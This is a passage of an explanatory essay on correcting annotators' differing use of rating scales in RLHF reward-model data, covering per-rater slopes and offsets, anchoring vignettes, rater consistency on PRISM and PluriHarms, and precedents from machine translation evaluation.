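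As a result, the basic method better predicts the rating a particular person will give, but it leaves the underlying reward model unchanged. If that model learned from strict raters to score medical replies too low, it will continue to do so.

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel pairs of replies and trained new chatbots on the new labels. Accuracy on the choices of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for one chatbot and 12.9 for another. It isn't clear that the correction for scale use caused these large gains, because the corrected and uncorrected rewards give the same order for two replies rated by the same person. The new labels may have helped because the reward model is more consistent than the people it learned from.

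In another experiment, a chatbot trained on uncorrected rewards got much worse once it had drifted far from its original behaviour, while one trained on corrected rewards did not. But if a correction makes all the rewards smaller, the penalty for drifting becomes stronger relative to them, which could help even if raters' use of the scale had not been the problem.

### Few ratings, unlucky raters and unsuitable models

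The method uses the common line for a person who has given no ratings. It did worse than the common line with about three ratings per person and better with five or more. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to do as well as the common line. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given at least five ratings.

Even so, the method predicted worse than the common line for 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%). Raj warns that people with few ratings and truly extreme habits may lose out, and that they may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Such people do get worse predictions than a fully personal line would give them, but they should usually get better ones than the common line gives, because the method moves their line at least part of the way toward their habits. The 392 are more likely to be fairly typical raters whose first few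 ratings happened to be unusual, along with some whose test ratings were unlucky. To find out whether the method is unfair to underrepresented groups, an audit would have to separate raters with truly extreme habits from typical raters who only looked unusual at first.

The correction failed worst on HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but doesn't identify the raters. Raj therefore treated these five qualities as if they were five raters. When the reward model was trained on coherence ratings, the correction reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B as the underlying language model, but nearly tripled it with Llama-3-8B and more than doubled it with Yi-1.5-34B.

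In both failures, the reward model gave almost the same score to every reply. This makes a slope hard to estimate, because its noise variance is the variance of the errors divided by *n* times the variance of the scores. When the scores hardly vary, a little noise can produce a very large slope. Raj regards the link between near-constant scores and the failures as an observation, not proof of the cause. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method helped with all three reward models Raj tried, so the reversals don't show that it fails for human raters. They do suggest checking that the reward model distinguishes between replies before relying on the slopes.

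### Scale use or different values

A person's slope depends on more than how widely they spread their ratings. The reward model learns from everyone's choices, so its score reflects the average taste. Someone with unusual taste will have a low slope even if they use the scale exactly like the average rater. If *h*ᵢ is the person's own opinion of each reply and *b* is their stretch, the fitted slope is

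*b* × Cov(*h*ᵢ, *r*) / Var(*r*),

which is the stretch multiplied by a measure of how far the person's opinions follow the average.

Suppose four replies have scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the second and fourth are short. Mina agrees with the average opinion but keeps to the middle of the scale. Theo uses the whole scale normally and likes short replies.

| Reward model's score | Mina's rating | Theo's rating | Fitted line for either |
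|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| 40 | 45 | 75 | 45 |
| 60 | 55 | 25 | 55 |
| 80 | 65 | 75 | 65 |

Mina and Theo both have an average of 50 and a slope of 0.5, so the method can't distinguish between them. If a developer tries to put everyone on a common scale by doubling each rating's distance from 50, Mina's ratings become 20, 40, 60 and 80, which is right. Theo's become 0, 100, 0 and 100, so his liking for short replies counts twice as much as it should.

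The scatter around the line gives a hint, since Mina's ratings lie exactly on it and Theo's don't. But careless ratings also scatter, so with real data a developer would also have to distinguish differences in taste from carelessness.

Raj attributes the variation in slopes on PRISM mainly to differences in values, because the slopes vary about 16 times as much as rating noise would explain. This is good evidence that people differ, but differences in scale use alone could produce the same variation. If the attribution is right, it is misleading to describe the method as calibrating raters, because the slopes would mostly measure what people want from a chatbot. If it is wrong, we still can't tell how much of the slope comes from raters stretching the scale.

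Offsets are ambiguous too. A person may rate every reply low because they reserve high numbers for perfection, or because they think chatbots sound more confident than their accuracy justifies. A developer who only wants to know which reply is better can ignore the difference, but it matters a great deal to one deciding whether a reply is good enough to show to anyone, because the second reason is a real complaint about the replies.

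Developers need to decide which disagreements between annotators they want to preserve before they choose a correction for scale use, because the correction can accidentally average those disagreements out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that current systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) differ strikingly in whether they preserve disagreements or average them out, and that technical reports often omit the reasons.

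### Ratings without a stable opinion

Mina and Theo have definite opinions, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators don't, and that researchers should establish whether ratings reflect preferences before asking how to combine them. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

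The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange twice and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to raters having no real preference, mostly about greetings and factual answers. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such a reply can seem balanced at one moment and evasive at the next. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, and they chose the cases because the ratings conflicted, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

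PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Of 281 comparisons, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average ratings of these two prompts also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Perhaps maximising power sounds more like ordinary engineering, so annotators may not have seen the prompts as equivalent, even though the researchers did. Designers of vignettes face the same risk when they assume that readers will interpret a vignette as they do.

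Ghafouri and colleagues then compared annotators by consistency. For each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of a person's ratings by the variance they would expect from randomly selected prompts. People with lower ratios, whom they call more consistent, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (about 11%) changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 (about 7%) changed when only the less consistent half did, so the 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two.

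The ratio may also depend on where people set their thresholds. Suppose the prompts' harm levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and five prompts about privacy have levels of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater gives 100 to everything above 40 and 0 to the rest. A permissive rater does the same with a threshold of 75. The strict rater gives all five privacy prompts 100, so the ratio is 0. The permissive rater gives three of them 0 and two of them 100, so the ratio is 1.6. Both raters follow their own rule, but the permissive one looks erratic. Some of the 13-point difference could therefore come from scale use, and a developer who removed "inconsistent" raters would tend to remove permissive ones.

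The researchers acknowledge another limit of consistency checks. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and if each applies their own meaning every time, repeating questions won't reveal the difference. The researchers recommend testing for differential item functioning (DIF), as survey researchers do, and choosing a remedy based on the cause. If annotators have different values, a developer might train a model that adapts to each user. If they understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite it.

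### How vignettes would work for annotators

Anchoring vignettes could help separate raters' scale use from their values, because they show how a person rates something whose level is already known. In annotation, the vignettes would be sample replies that everybody rates. No study seems to have tested how well the method's two assumptions hold in annotation, so what follows is reasoning from survey research.

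Response consistency should be easier to satisfy here than in surveys where people rate themselves, because annotators rate only other people's or machines' work. They have no disability benefit to justify through their ratings, and Deaton's worry about empathy mostly disappears. The assumption could still fail if annotators recognised the anchors as a test and rated them more carefully, or if all the anchors were factual and annotators rated poems more generously than factual answers.

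Vignette equivalence becomes the harder assumption. When people disagree about how well a woman who needs reading glasses can see, at least some of them are mistaken. When annotators disagree about how good a reply is, they may all have understood it perfectly. If *v*ᵢₖ is the amount by which annotator *i*'s considered opinion of anchor *k* differs from the average opinion, their rating is

*R*ᵢₖ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ(*θ*ₖ + *v*ᵢₖ).

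A correction that assumes *v*ᵢₖ is zero will treat any nonzero *v*ᵢₖ as part of the person's shift or stretch, and then remove it from all their other ratings.

Suppose Nadia and Paul use the scale the same way, and the anchor is a chatbot's refusal to joke about religion. Nadia approves of it, but Paul finds it prim.

| | Nadia, raw | Paul, raw | Nadia, corrected | Paul, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
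| Anchor: a refusal to joke | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Another refusal | 75 | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| A correct sum | 90 | 90 | 70 | 110 |

The correction lowers all of Nadia's ratings by 20 and raises all of Paul's by 20. This removes their real disagreement about refusals and creates a false one about arithmetic. Using the sum as the anchor would correctly have left their ratings unchanged.

### Choosing the anchors

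A good anchor has a level that doesn't depend on people's values, and it resembles the replies that annotators normally rate. These aims conflict, as three candidates show.

| Anchor | Do annotators see the same level? | Would their scale use carry over to ordinary replies? |
|---|---|---|
| The darkness of a grey circle | Almost certainly | Only in part |
| A reply with errors that anyone can check | Mostly, if they notice the errors | Probably well |
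| A reply to a contested question | No | Very well, but mixed with their opinions |

Neutral pictures are the safest items to use for correcting scale use, because they are unlikely to erase real differences in values, such as a disagreement about religion. But Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use carries over only partly from one topic to another, and nobody seems to have measured how far it carries over to chatbot replies. Correcting with pictures might therefore leave much of the difference in raters' scale use in place.

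Replies with checkable errors look like the best compromise. A developer could write three answers to a request to convert a recipe from cups to grams, with every quantity right in the first, one wrong in the second and all wrong in the third. An annotator who missed a mistake would think the reply was better than it was and so seem generous, so the instructions should point out the mistakes. People may still disagree about how much one wrong quantity matters. Trivial subjects should keep that disagreement small, and using several subjects would keep an annotator's strong feelings about one of them, such as baking, from determining their whole correction.

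Such anchors would resolve the case of Mina and Theo. If replies with known errors have average ratings of 20, 50 and 80, Mina will rate them about 35, 50 and 65, a stretch of 0.5, and Theo will rate them 20, 50 and 80, a stretch of 1. Correcting for stretch expands her ratings and leaves his unchanged, so his preference for short replies keeps its proper weight.

Contested replies are more useful for checking a correction than as anchors. A developer could correct the ratings using replies about recipes as anchors, then look at the ratings of replies about religion. Any disagreement that the correction removes there probably came from differences in scale use. The remaining disagreement reflects a mixture of different values, different readings of the question and noise. Repeated ratings could help to estimate the noise.

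Bland replies aren't automatically good anchors either. The participant who rated "Hi there!" 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello" had no idea what the numbers should mean for it, even though it is clearly a suitable answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest collecting repeated ratings of "clear case" items, such as obviously wrong or exceptionally good replies, to find out how much an attentive annotator's ratings normally vary. The same items could also be used to measure shift and stretch.

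Another way to find anchors is to pick items on which raters already agree, as Zhao and colleagues did with their paintings. They note that the experts agree on the resulting scale, but that it isn't universal. This method also tends to exclude controversial items, which is an advantage here. But raw ratings can agree by coincidence, for example when a strict rater likes an item more than a generous rater does, so it would be sensible to check the chosen anchors with new raters.

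The number of anchors needed depends on how noisy the ratings are. With PRISM's figures, five anchors would give a person's own offset about half the weight, and raising it to 80% would take about 19. That is a lot to add for someone who rates 30 replies, but not for a professional who rates thousands. Ratings of carefully written anchors may also be less noisy than ratings of ordinary conversations. Estimating a person's stretch requires anchors at well-separated levels, for the same reason that Raj's slopes failed when the scores hardly varied.

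One set of anchors at the start wouldn't be enough for a long project. Kharyal and colleagues point to research on how people adjust their internal standards over time, and Benjamin and colleagues found that much of a person's shift is temporary. Annotators should therefore rate some anchors in every session, mixed in with ordinary replies so they don't stand out.

### What annotation projects have tried

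The closest precedent comes from machine translation. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether a system translated some languages well enough to put into use. Different people evaluate Hindi and Portuguese, and they rate different sentences, so a higher average for one language might only mean that its evaluators were more lenient.

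Everyone therefore also rated how closely the meanings matched in the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and a human one. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier evaluators agreed and which covered the whole five-point scale. If the agreed average was 3.0 and an evaluator's was 3.2, they would subtract 0.2 from the evaluator's other scores. In the main analysis, they applied one such shift to each language.

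The correction moved translation from Portuguese into English from fifth to second among 14 languages, and translation from Hindi from first to third. The new order fits what the researchers expected, since the system had learned from about 57 million Portuguese sentence pairs and fewer than 9 million Hindi ones. Across languages and directions, the scores' correlation with an automatic measure of quality rose from 0.797 to 0.854.

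They also tried correcting for stretch, using the scores for professional human translations as a second fixed point. The correlation was then 0.839, slightly lower than with the shift alone. This correction assumes that human translations are equally good in every language, which may not be true, so the lower correlation may reflect a poor anchor and is weak evidence about whether evaluators differ in stretch. There was no true ranking to compare with, and the automatic measure has its own faults. The researchers acknowledge that comparing two English sentences is a different task from comparing a sentence with its translation. They assume that evaluators apply the same standard to both, which is the assumption of response consistency.

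More often, projects try to change how raters score instead of adjusting the scores afterward. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot advice, two raters first score the same ten responses and discuss any whose scores differ by two or more points. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five recorded sessions and met with a moderator before rating the other material. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding of what "helpful" means, which adjusting the scores can't. But it can also persuade a rater with a minority view to rate like everyone else, and it doesn't measure any remaining differences in scale use.

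Other projects build the anchors into the scale or ask for reasons. In *Goldilocks* (2021), annotators place each item on a scale by comparing it with items already placed there, and one experiment tested whether sharing those items made people more consistent. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes a method that uses an annotator's written explanation to turn a choice among four categories into a score from 0 to 100. The method aims to bring people's scores together when they actually agree and keep them apart when they don't. An explanation such as "too long for me" would identify Theo's taste, which his numbers alone can't do. But the method depends on people giving their real reasons, and on somebody or something interpreting them correctly.

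Nobody appears to have published a preference dataset that uses anchoring vignettes to correct the ratings, though companies may have tried it privately. Nathan Lambert (2026), in the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and says that no open model has yet been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

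A public test would be fairly simple. Annotators would rate replies and anchors and also make some pairwise comparisons. Researchers would train one reward model on the raw ratings and another on the corrected ones, then see which better predicts the pairwise choices of people whose ratings neither model was trained on. Accuracy could change because the correction would alter how different people's ratings combine. If every annotator rated a large random sample of the replies, shifts would mostly average out and the correction might add little. It should help most when strict and generous raters work on different subjects.
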